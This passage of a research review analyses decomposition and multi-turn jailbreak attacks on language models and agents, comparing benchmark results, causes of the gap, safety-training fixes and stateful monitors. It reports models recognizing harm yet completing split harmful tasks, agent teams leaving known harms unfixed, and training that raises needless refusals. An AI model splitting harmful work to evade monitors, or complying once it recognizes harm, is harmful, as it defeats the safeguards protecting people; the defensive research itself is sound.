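So Sol completed at least 106 (45%) of the 237 tasks it had refused outright. The same calculation gives at least 145 of 235 (62%) for GPT-5 and 99 of 244 (41%) for Claude Opus 5. These minimums are new calculations from the published rates. A rerun would change the set of refusals slightly, but small changes in the totals would leave the minimums well above zero.

Success rates on whole tasks are even less informative about how models differ on split tasks. All five models from the two families had a 0% success rate on whole tasks, but their rates on split tasks ranged from 42.7% for Opus 5 to 68.3% for GPT-5-mini.

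Applying a standard correction to the direct result would give only a rough estimate of the split result. In DecompBench, splitting lowered the refusal rate by 77 to 84 points for the six agents that refused most whole tasks. So few refusals remained that a seven-point error could be the difference between refusing 10% of split tasks and refusing 17%. The correction also would not transfer to another test. On the biosecurity questions, splitting raised the success rate by 44 points for GPT-5 but by only 4 points for o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions when asked directly.

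### The order mostly does

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n models with no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. None of the three papers reports this figure for whole and split tasks, so the correlations here are also new calculations. For refusals in DecompBench, with rank 1 for the agent that refused most, the working is:

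| Agent | Rank on whole tasks | Rank on split tasks | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The d² column adds up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/336 ≈ 0.93.

Brown and colleagues also tested seven models, the six in the first table and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two pairs of neighbors swap ranks when the questions are split: GPT-5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o3 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sum of squared rank differences is again 4, and the correlation is 0.93. The correlation is also 0.93 in a second version of the test, for which the researchers trained the splitter to write better pieces. In MOSAIC-Bench, only Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 swap ranks among the four models, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

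High correlations are more likely to arise by chance when there are fewer models. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven models, only 17 agree at least this closely with a given ranking, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either 0.93. With four models, 4 of the 24 possible orders give a correlation of 0.80 or more, so MOSAIC-Bench alone would be weak evidence.

The five non-Claude models rank in the same order on whole and split questions, so the selection bias in the two Claude models' direct scores doesn't explain the high correlation.

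### Close results and conflicting ones

Some of the ranks depend on very small differences. GPT-5 refused 235 whole tasks in DecompBench and Sol refused 237, a difference that another run could easily reverse. On split tasks, GPT-5 refused 23 and Sol refused 42. The whole-task results put the two models in the right order, but they were no basis for predicting that Sol, the newer model, would refuse nearly twice as many split tasks.

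The changes in rank are equally uncertain. Sol refused only five more split tasks than Opus 5. GPT-5-mini and GLM-5.3 differed by 1.5 points on whole tasks, while the standard deviation across GPT-5-mini's three runs was 5.1 points.

The reversal of Sonnet and Opus in MOSAIC-Bench may also be noise. The published direct rates can't be shares of all 199 chains of tickets, because one rate is 20.4%, while 40 successes would give 20.1% and 41 would give 20.6%. All four rates fit a set of 54 chains, with 0, 1, 5 and 11 successes. If the direct test used 54 chains, Sonnet's better result depends on a single chain. On split tasks, Opus produced exploitable code in 106 chains and Sonnet in 117, which is also too close to establish which is safer.

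Results were less consistent on the older benchmark MT-AgentRisk, where Kothamasu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused more whole tasks than GPT-5-mini (54.5% against 46.0%) but fewer split ones (19.5% against 24.4%). The two models come from different families and had one run each. The reversal still shows that the order can depend on the tasks, since Haiku was slightly ahead on both whole and split tasks in DecompBench.

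A buyer is likely to care more about completed attacks than about refusals, but refusal rates on whole tasks are less useful for predicting completions. Across the seven DecompBench agents, the rank correlation between refusals on whole tasks and completions on split tasks is −0.14, where −1 would mean that agents that refuse more always complete less. The correlation is weak mostly because of Qwen3-Coder, which refused the fewest whole tasks but also completed the fewest split ones, because it often tried and failed. Without it, the correlation is −0.83. The refusal rate on whole tasks may therefore help a buyer choose between models of similar ability, but it can mislead if one of them is much weaker.

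### Few models in each family

Most of the evidence that models keep their order comes from comparing models from different developers, but a developer who wants to reuse a result needs the order to hold within one model family. In the first table, 12 of the 13 pairs of models from the same family and test keep their order. The exception is Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

This is weaker evidence than 13 independent pairs would be, because the pairs overlap. Six of them come from the four OpenAI models that answered the biosecurity questions, and GPT-5 appears in two of the tests. If the direct and split results were unrelated, two models would still keep their order half the time, and three would do so one time in six. For Claude, the only evidence is three separate pairs, one of which changed order.

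Size and generation also tend to change together. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and Opus 5 is a large one from 2026, so we can't tell from comparing them whether size or generation made Opus refuse more. The OpenAI results are slightly easier to interpret. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 are from the same generation, and the larger model refused 3.4 points more of the split tasks. From GPT-5 to Sol, a later generation, the increase was 7.5 points. GPT-5 and Sol had only one run each, so the results only weakly suggest that newer safety training contributed more than size. Newer models are not always safer, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both whole and split questions.

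*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) can separate the effects of size and training more clearly, because it tested over 120 models, including open families whose members differ mainly in size. Its overall score combines safety, security and privacy. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score rose from 59.0 for the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to 73.4 at 4 billion, but by only three more points up to 27 billion. The researchers conclude that above about 4 billion parameters, how a developer trains a model for safety matters more than its size. A result for a large model might then be informative about a smaller one with the same safety training, but the study includes no decomposed tasks, so it can't confirm this.

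In the same study, scores on mostly direct prompts ranked two generations of a model family in the opposite order from scores for resisting jailbreaks. Between Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5, the direct score fell from 99.3 to 97.0, while the jailbreak score rose from 70.5 to 98.5. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the direct score fell from 97.5 to 95.6, while the jailbreak score rose from 51.4 to 90.2. In both families, a buyer who relied on the direct score would have chosen the model that was much easier to jailbreak. When scores are this close to 100, a two-point difference may reflect the choice of prompts more than the safety of the models.

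### Cisco's evidence from conversations

The main evidence against a stable order comes from a May 2026 study by researchers at Cisco, a company that sells network and security products. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models, meaning models whose weights are not public. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 together faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The attack success rates for nine of the models were:

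| Family | Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon | Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| | Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
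| | Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The four other Claude models in the study had rates of up to 3.64% on single prompts and between 13% and 16% in multi-turn conversations. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano had multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half the rate of the full GPT-5.4, so the flagship was not the safest model in its family on this test.

Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results do not reliably predict multi-turn ones. Across the nine models in the table, the rank correlation between single-turn and multi-turn rates is 0.40. It rises to 0.89 without the three Nova models, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from one developer's models.

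There is good reason to doubt that the Nova models are safer in conversation, since an attacker who can hold a conversation can also send a single prompt and stop. With the same goals, a capable attacker should therefore do at least as well in a conversation as with one message. The fall of 26 to 35 points probably reflects differences between the two tests, which used separate sets of prompts. Cisco's researchers also chose the prompts partly because they had worked in earlier attacks, so neither rate applies to ordinary harmful requests.

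The counting units also differ. The single-turn rate is a share of prompts, while the multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, which average about 4.8 per conversation. If 24.68% of attacks succeeded, as they did against GPT-5.4, and each conversation contained 4.8 independent attacks, about 74% of conversations would include at least one success. That share could be far lower if the successes were concentrated in a few conversations. Both the per-attack and per-conversation rates would correctly describe the same attacks, but readers could easily confuse them.

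Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. Its summary of the study recommends protections outside the model and connects the findings to its product Cisco AI Defense. The data still deserve consideration, but it would be good for an independent group to repeat the tests, particularly because Conley and Chang took the labels for successful attacks from an existing dataset and did not recheck them.

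The finding for Grok 4.1 Fast is more reliable because the two configurations are the same model and went through the same tests, so different prompts can't explain the difference in results. Turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn rate by 45 points but the single-prompt rate by only 10, so a developer who tested one request at a time would have greatly underestimated how much the setting matters.

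None of these results are for tasks split across separate sessions. One of the study's five attack strategies splits information into parts, but only within a single conversation.

### Conversations with the same goals

The order of the models is more stable in tests that keep the goals fixed. Brown and colleagues also put their fifty questions to the seven models in a multi-turn attack. The models ranked in the same order as for direct requests (a rank correlation of 1), although two pairs were less than a percentage point apart. The rates changed a great deal, rising from 3.0% to 20.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 15.0% to 52.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

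Steinberg and Gal repeated their experiment with all three tickets in one continuing session. The success rate was about 63% for GPT-5.3 and 60% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3's rate was still higher, but the gap shrank from 24 points to under 4. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were both at about 43%. All four rates were still far higher than those for direct requests.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 fixed medical conversations. In each one, a user with serious symptoms announces a plan to self-treat, asks for medication advice and then asks two follow-up questions. The model's first reply was unsafe in 26.4% of conversations. Of the conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4% later included unsafe advice. An automated judge scored the replies, and it agreed with physicians' final labels on 94.3% of the replies they checked.

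| Model | First reply unsafe | Later unsafe advice after a safe first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 70.9% |

The models keep the same order within both families, and the rank correlation across all eight models is 0.81. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.4 Mini in the medical test, whereas Cisco found the opposite in its multi-turn attacks. The medical test sent every model the same user messages regardless of its replies, while Cisco's attackers could adapt. Each result could be right for its kind of conversation, so anyone who says one model in a family is safer than another has to name the test.

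In a similar but less controlled comparison, *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly lower correlation of 0.73 between single-turn and multi-turn rankings of 13 open models. The single-turn and multi-turn sets contain different questions, which may account for some of the disagreement between the rankings.

### More tries or a different kind of attack

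Multi-turn attacks may succeed more often simply because they give the attacker more tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a 1% chance of success per try becomes about 60% over 90 independent tries, even though no single try is more effective.

The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of complying with any harmful request each time someone sends it, while model B always complies with 5% of harmful requests and never with the rest. With one try per request, the success rates are 2% for A and 5% for B, so A looks safer. With 50 tries, A's rate rises to 64% and B's stays at 5%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting how many tries an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, which would reveal this kind of difference.

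Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to an older model, Llama 2 7B, up to 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies more varied. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, but the jailbreak method seems to have added little beyond repetition.

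Repetition could explain much of what Cisco found. If each try had a 2.74% chance of success, as a single prompt did, an attacker would need about ten tries to reach GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate of 24.68%. The same calculation gives five or six tries for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok with reasoning off. An adaptive conversation can easily include that many. Repetition can't explain the results for Nova, because extra tries never lower the chance of at least one success.

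The argument is much weaker for decomposed tasks, because every necessary piece must succeed, whereas an attacker who repeats a request needs only one success. If GPT-5.6 Sol had refused each piece independently and as often as it refused whole tasks, it would have answered all six pieces of a typical task less than once in ten million attempts. Splitting works because the model treats the pieces differently from the whole, even though the extra requests give it more chances to refuse.

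DecompBench did repeat the direct requests. Over three runs, GPT-5-mini received 759 whole tasks and completed none. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 0.4% per attempt. Even at that limit, an attacker would need roughly 290 tries per task to match the 68% success rate on split tasks.

The repetition argument is more plausible for the biosecurity questions, because each attack could call the model up to twelve times. Brown and colleagues tried three jailbreak methods that never split the question, with the same limit on calls. Against each of the two Claude models, the best of the three did at least as well as splitting, reaching 46.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 67.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other two did worse than splitting against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Against GPT-5, the best reached 18.7%, compared with 45.3% for splitting. Some of that difference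 comes from guessing. An attacker who guessed after every refusal could raise the 18.7% to as much as 39%, if all the failures were refusals. Splitting was probably still more effective against GPT-5, but perhaps by only six points.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities they estimate are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately. To illustrate the first condition, they examine a study in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method generated 392 replies for each harmful prompt and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the older method generated only one. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would contain at least one success 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

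DecompBench's success rates for whole and split tasks largely meet the first condition, because an attack counts as successful in either case only if it produces the same changes in the environment. Rates from different benchmarks don't meet it. GPT-5's success rate on split tasks is 64.4% in DecompBench and 45.3% on the biosecurity questions, but the first is the share of office tasks completed and the second is the share of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, so their average would have no clear meaning.

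The second condition can fail even when the goals and the number of tries are the same. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 10% for both whole and split tasks, and the judge recognizes 90% of successes in each case. Refusals of whole tasks are easy to identify, so it wrongly counts only 2% of those failures as successes. Failed split tasks often look nearly complete, and it wrongly counts 20% of them. The measured rates would be 10.8% and 27%, a gap of 16 points where none exists.

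A tester can detect this problem by having people check a sample of successes and failures at each scope and for each model. Kothamasu and colleagues had one person check 150 of the language-model judge's decisions and found 91% agreement, but they don't give separate figures for whole and split tasks. The risk is smaller there because scripts alone decided about 75% of the checkpoints. Errors of this kind are unlikely to change the conclusion when the gap is 40 points or more, but they could easily reverse the order of two models from the same family that are five points apart.

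Testers should also fix the number of tries before they see any results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting the success rate per try and after several preset numbers of tries, along with the rule for stopping once an attack succeeds. It cautions that these rates depend on the attack method and the judge as well as the model. A developer ranking the models in a family should therefore test each one with the same attacker, judge and number of tries.

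## Finding out what causes the gap

A model may help with a harmful task that is split into steps because it never receives the steps together. It may also receive them all but fail to detect their combined purpose, or detect that purpose and help anyway. Developers need to know which happened because each cause has a different fix. For example, more refusal training won't help a model that can't detect that a request is part of a larger task.

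Leaving aside pieces that the model refuses for their own sake, the chance that it refuses a split task is roughly

P(refusal) = h × i × r

where h is the share of tasks in which the model has all the pieces, i is the share of those in which it recognizes the harmful purpose, and r is the share of those in which it then refuses. If h is zero, improving i and r changes nothing.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
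|---|---|---|
| Missing history | Run the same pieces in separate sessions and in one session | In one session, the success rate falls to about the rate for direct requests |
| Missed purpose | Keep everything in one session, then ask a copy of the model what the pieces achieve together, or read its written reasoning | The model can't describe the goal, or describes it without identifying the harm |
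| Failure to refuse | The same test as for missed purpose | The model identifies the harm and completes the task anyway |

Researchers should ask the question about purpose in a copy of the session after the work is done, because asking it earlier could make the model more cautious.

### All the tickets in one session

When Steinberg and Gal ran all three MOSAIC-Bench tickets in one session instead of three, an agent working on the last ticket still had the first two in its history. The share of the gap that this closes is

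(separate sessions − one session) / (separate sessions − direct request)

For GPT-5.3, that is 22.6 / (85.9 − 20.4), or about 35%.

| Agent | Drop in success with one session | Full gap between separate tickets and direct request | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 22.6 points | 65.5 points | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.4 points | 58.8 points | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.4 points | 51.4 points | 20% |
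| GPT-5.4 | 2.0 points | 52.5 points | 4% |

Steinberg and Gal write that the single session closes about half the gap at the median, but their published rates don't support this. Closing half would take a drop of 26 to 33 points, depending on the agent, and the largest drop was 22.6. For the four agents that received the direct requests, the median share of the gap closed is about 23%. The other five did not receive them, so their full gaps are unknown, and the Gemini and Kimi agents barely changed. The lower figures strengthen the paper's main conclusion that missing history can't explain most of the gap.

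The experiment may still understate the effect of missing history, because the agents could read the code from earlier tickets even in separate sessions.

The direct requests differed from the tickets in wording as well as in the number of sessions. They described how the finished code should behave, which no single ticket does. In one refusal that Steinberg and Gal quote, Claude Opus 4.6 called the request an explicit demand for a vulnerability. Some of the remaining gap therefore probably comes from the wording. Pasting the three tickets into one prompt would show how much, but Steinberg and Gal don't report such a run.

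Their tests of code reviewers suggest that the agents could recognize the problem. Sonnet 4.6 approved 21.6% of the exploitable combined changes when it reviewed them as an ordinary senior engineer, but only 3.0% when told to review them as a security tester. When it wrote the code with all three tickets in its history, it produced exploitable code in about 43% of chains. Reviewing is easier in one respect, because the reviewer has the finished code and an instruction to judge it. But the difference suggests that Sonnet often failed to use its ability to recognize security problems while writing the code.

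### Every piece in one prompt

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) removed the problem of missing history by putting every piece in a single prompt. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and had a model write three versions of each, split into two, three or four incomplete fragments. Connecting the fragments required more inference in each successive version. The prompt ended with a neutral question asking the tested model to combine the information. The control prompt contained the original request word for word instead of the fragments.

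The prompts contained either no other text or up to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from books. An automated judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counted as unsafe. The "safety ratio" therefore counts incomplete answers as safe, along with refusals.

With no other text in the prompt, the safety ratio averaged 99.9% for whole requests and 55.6% for fragments across 15 models. With 64,000 tokens of added text, the averages fell to 94.5% and 41.9%. So even when a short prompt contained every piece, about 44% of the fragmented attacks succeeded on average.

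Models in the same family also scored differently on fragments despite perfect scores on whole requests. At the longest length, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored 100% on whole requests. On fragments, GPT-5.2 averaged 78% and GPT-5.1 averaged 61%, while Haiku averaged 71% and the larger Sonnet averaged 52%.

To test whether the gap arises because models can't put the fragments together, Fu and colleagues gave three models fragments of harmless goals. The models reconstructed at least 95% of the goals in every condition. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20b reconstructed all the harmless goals split into four fragments at the longest length, but its safety ratio on the matching harmful goals was 40%.

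For the same model, Fu and colleagues used its written reasoning to classify its unsafe answers at three levels of reasoning effort, with 16,000 tokens of text:

| Reasoning effort | Safe answer | Unsafe, harm not recognized | Unsafe, harm recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, in 78% of the unsafe answers, the model worked out the procedure without recognizing that it was harmful. At high effort the share is 57%, so a substantial part of the unsafe answers there come from the model recognizing the harm but failing to refuse.

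The table also gives rough values for i and r. If the model recognized the harm in every case where it answered safely, i rose from 27% at low effort to 87% at high effort, and r rose from 26% to 88%. These are new calculations, and the values may be too high because some answers counted as safe may only have been incomplete. They suggest that extra reasoning helped the model recognize harm and act on it, which could also explain why turning on reasoning helped Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's multi-turn tests.

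Fu and colleagues also found that it helped to instruct models to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. The safety ratio rose from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2 and from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1. This reminder would have helped little if the models had been unable to recognize the harm, so in many cases they probably had the ability and didn't use it. However, the instruction also increased GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless but sensitive questions from 2.3% to 13.3%.

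These prompts differ from decomposed tasks in three important ways. The fragments already contained much of the harmful information, so the answers may have given an attacker little that was new. In 53.7% of cases, at least one fragment contained some sign of danger, whereas nearly all the pieces in DecompBench are harmless. The models also had to combine the fragments, while in a decomposed task the attacker can do that elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows what a model may do when it has the full history, which helps in judging whether supplying that history would solve the problem.

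### Subtasks from another agent

A similar failure occurs when one AI agent divides up work for another. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer on 300 tasks. The user's instructions were always harmless, and the danger came from the surroundings or the result of the work. For example, an email the user wanted handled might be a phishing attempt.

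Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. When GPT-5 acted as an orchestrator, dividing each task into subtasks for Sonnet to carry out, the rate was 92.7%. The rate was about 90% when Sonnet filled both roles, so the choice of orchestrator doesn't explain the increase. The step limits may explain part of the increase, since the two-agent system could take up to 25 steps and Sonnet alone could take only 15.

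Almost all the refusals in the two-agent system came from the orchestrator before it had assigned any work. To find out why Sonnet so rarely refused subtasks, Ding and colleagues selected 43 tasks that it had refused in all three runs when working alone, but that the two-agent system had never refused. They then gave Sonnet, again working alone, three versions of each task:

| What Sonnet received | Tasks in which it caused harm |
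|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| All the orchestrator's subtasks together | 79.1% |
| Sonnet's own reconstruction of the instruction from the subtasks | 86.1% |

If missing history were the whole explanation, putting the subtasks together should have brought the rate down to about 28%. Ding and colleagues conclude that the subtasks hide the user's intent, which would otherwise have helped Sonnet recognize the danger. Their conclusion fits the missed-purpose explanation, although the user had no harmful purpose to discover. A detailed list of steps may also make a model more likely to follow instructions without checking them. Because the researchers chose the 43 tasks for their extreme results, the size of the difference doesn't apply to all 300 tasks.

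When the Claude models refused tasks on their own, they nearly always did so at the first step and rarely reconsidered later. Checking mainly at the start is poorly suited to a split task because the first step is usually harmless.

Records of the runs also contain other failures. In tasks involving harmful code, neither Sonnet nor the larger Claude Opus 4.5 opened the setup scripts before running them, so both missed available evidence. In another task, Opus recognized a gambling website but still wrote a trading guide for it, which is a failure to refuse. One model can therefore fail for different reasons on different tasks, so a developer shouldn't assume that a single fix will address every failure.

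### Responsibility in teams of agents

An agent may also notice a problem and treat it as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that it should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

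With Claude Mythos Preview, the programs built by teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than those built by single agents. The difference was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on the other.

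To look for a cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model check the records for three behaviors: testing the finished program, discovering that it could harm patients, and trying to fix it. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much of a difference remains after accounting for other factors. The single agents' advantage in the sepsis task was 24.1 points across the models. It fell to 18.4 after accounting for testing, 16.8 after adding discovery and 3.9 after adding attempts at a fix. Together, the three behaviors account for 84% of the advantage.

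The gap shrank most when attempts at a fix were added to the regression, which suggests that many teams discovered the harm but didn't try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The result is a correlation, and how much each behavior appears to matter depends partly on the order in which the behaviors were added. The evidence was also weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

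The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification. Letting the agents use a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. These agents were cooperating on a legitimate project, so the results don't measure resistance to an attacker. But a programming agent given one MOSAIC-Bench ticket may likewise treat the combined effect of the tickets as outside its assignment.

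### Can training on single requests fix the problem?

Training on single requests can help in conversations. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five open models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 400 single-turn examples. Each example pairs a harmful request with a safe answer and a rejected one. They then tested the models on seven kinds of multi-turn attack that had not appeared in training.

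Standard methods of this type compare whole answers. TRACE gives more weight to the parts of a safe answer that lead toward a refusal. For each token yⱼ in that answer, it calculates

rⱼ = log π_ref(yⱼ) − log π_abl(yⱼ)

where π_ref is the probability that the original model gives to the token, and π_abl is the probability in a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. A high r means that the token is characteristic of refusing. TRACE then adds a discounted share of the scores that follow:

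Gⱼ = rⱼ + λGⱼ₊₁

TRACE therefore credits the opening words of a refusal for what comes after them. Against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time on average when later tokens did not count (λ = 0) and 27.1% when λ was 0.5. TRACE also trains the model to avoid selected parts of the rejected answer and likely substitutes for them, with a penalty meant to limit changes to the model's other behavior.

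With TRACE, the attack success rate averaged 29.0% across all five models and seven attacks, compared with 51.9% for the best alternative method for each model, trained on the same examples. TRACE had the lowest rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by no more than 1.23 points.

However, single-turn training doesn't always help. Five of the seven alternative methods left Llama easier to attack in conversation than it was before training, and all seven did the same to Qwen-3.6-27B.

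With TRACE, the strongest attack still succeeded 54% of the time on average, and 77% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B. The trained Llama model also refused 17.2% of safe prompts in one test, up from 5.5% before training. With a milder setting, it refused 12.2%, and attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time on average.

In the published baselines, the seven multi-turn rates for the original Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for the original Llama-3.1-8B, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Several results for the alternative methods also recur across models. The reported improvement over the original Qwen-3.5-27B is therefore unreliable, and an independent group should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the exact figures.

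Fu and colleagues tested two other safety-training methods on a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Both raised its safety ratio on whole requests from 72% to 100%. On fragments, the ratio rose from 34% to 82% with SafePATH but only to 55% with STAR-1. A developer who tested only whole requests would have missed this difference. Both trained models also refused more than a third of harmless prompts, up from 1.6% before training.

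### Why this may not work across separate sessions

No comparable training result appears to exist for decomposed tasks with no shared history, and the theory behind TRACE gives a reason to doubt that the method would extend to them. Under certain assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that the trained model's risk over a conversation is at most

[1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B measures the original model's risk in the situations the trained model encounters, and ρ is the share of B that comes from situations matching the harmful intent of a training example. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed harmful output on those examples. ε allows for differences between the examples and real conversations, and L is any risk training added elsewhere. With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 2, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the limit is about half of B.

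A harmless piece of a task, sent in a new session, doesn't express the harmful intent of any training example, so ρ is zero and the formula doesn't guarantee any reduction in risk. That risk also covers only unsafe replies, and every reply to a decomposed task may be safe in itself.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* argues that better classification of single requests can't solve this problem, because ordinary users send the same requests. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* and *TwinGate* (2026) both propose stateful monitors, which don't depend on retraining the model.

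### Choosing a fix

When the steps of a harmful task arrive in separate sessions and the model cannot see earlier sessions, the missing history is enough to explain the gap. The model cannot infer the overall purpose from what it sees, so the developer has to supply the missing information or have another system look for links between the requests.

Supplying the history will probably not be enough, though. It closed only 4% to 35% of the gap in MOSAIC-Bench, and many attacks in the other experiments succeeded even when the model had every piece. In those cases, the evidence suggests that the main cause is the model failing to recognize the purpose of the task, especially when it does little reasoning. Models could usually assemble the pieces, and they often recognized the harm when told to look for it. A developer can add such an instruction, allow more reasoning or give a separate reviewer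 the combined work, but these measures require more computation and cause some unnecessary refusals.

If a model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse, it needs training to act on what it recognizes, even when the harm becomes apparent late in a task. In a team of agents, one agent also needs responsibility for the final result and the authority to change it.

The balance between these causes may differ in newer models, which could be better at recognizing a harmful purpose. A developer could check by running DecompBench with separate sessions, with one continuing session, and with one continuing session plus an instruction to consider what the pieces achieve together. Kothamasu and colleagues ran only the first version. If refusals rise mainly in the second run, missing history is the larger problem. If they rise mainly in the third, the model had the information but needed the instruction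 to examine it. If they stay low in all three, the model's written reasoning should help show whether it missed the harm or recognized it and complied anyway.

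## Testing the deployed service as well as the model

A test of the model alone can make a service look more dangerous than it is. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught most of the exploitable MOSAIC-Bench changes when it reviewed them. If it reviewed its own code equally well, an ordinary review step would reduce the share of ticket chains in which the service lets through exploitable code from 58.8% to about 13%, and a security review would reduce it to about 2%.

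Testing the model alone can also understate the risk. The deployed service may pass some requests to a weaker fallback model, give the model tools and memory that the test left out, or have no safeguard that connects one session with another. Evaluators therefore have to test the model together with the safeguards that work across requests.

### How a stateful monitor works

Researchers have tested four main designs of stateful monitor, which differ in what they store, how they group requests and when they act.

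| Design | What it stores | How it groups requests | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user monitor | Each user's most suspicious requests | By account | When a classifier labels the user harmful |
| Sequential monitor | The conversation so far | By conversation | When the suspicion score passes a set threshold |
| Retrieval-based monitor | Past requests from many sessions | By likely shared purpose | When a classifier judges a new request and its nearest matches harmful |
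| Clustering monitor | Summaries of groups, with their most suspicious requests | By similar content, across accounts | When a second model judges the combined evidence harmful |

### Monitoring one user

Brown and colleagues first tried a filter, Llama Guard 3, that judged each request separately. Its AUC on pieces of decomposed tasks was 0.60. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Training the filter on examples of the same attack raised its AUC only to 0.76.

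Their per-user monitor scores every request and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious from the user's whole history. A monitor that kept only the most recent requests would lose an early step of a harmful task once enough other requests had followed it. At each new request, a classifier reads the stored ones and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the service denies the user's later requests. Using the stored history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard.

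False alarms remained a serious problem. When Brown and colleagues set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful cases, only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. Their table calls the other 81% to 87% the "false positive rate", which normally means the share of innocent users flagged. But in every row the figure equals one minus the share of correct flags, so it appears to be the share of flags that were wrong. The harmless users in this test were harder to tell apart from attackers than most customers of a real service would be, because they too were asking split-up questions about hazardous subjects.

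### Reading a conversation in order

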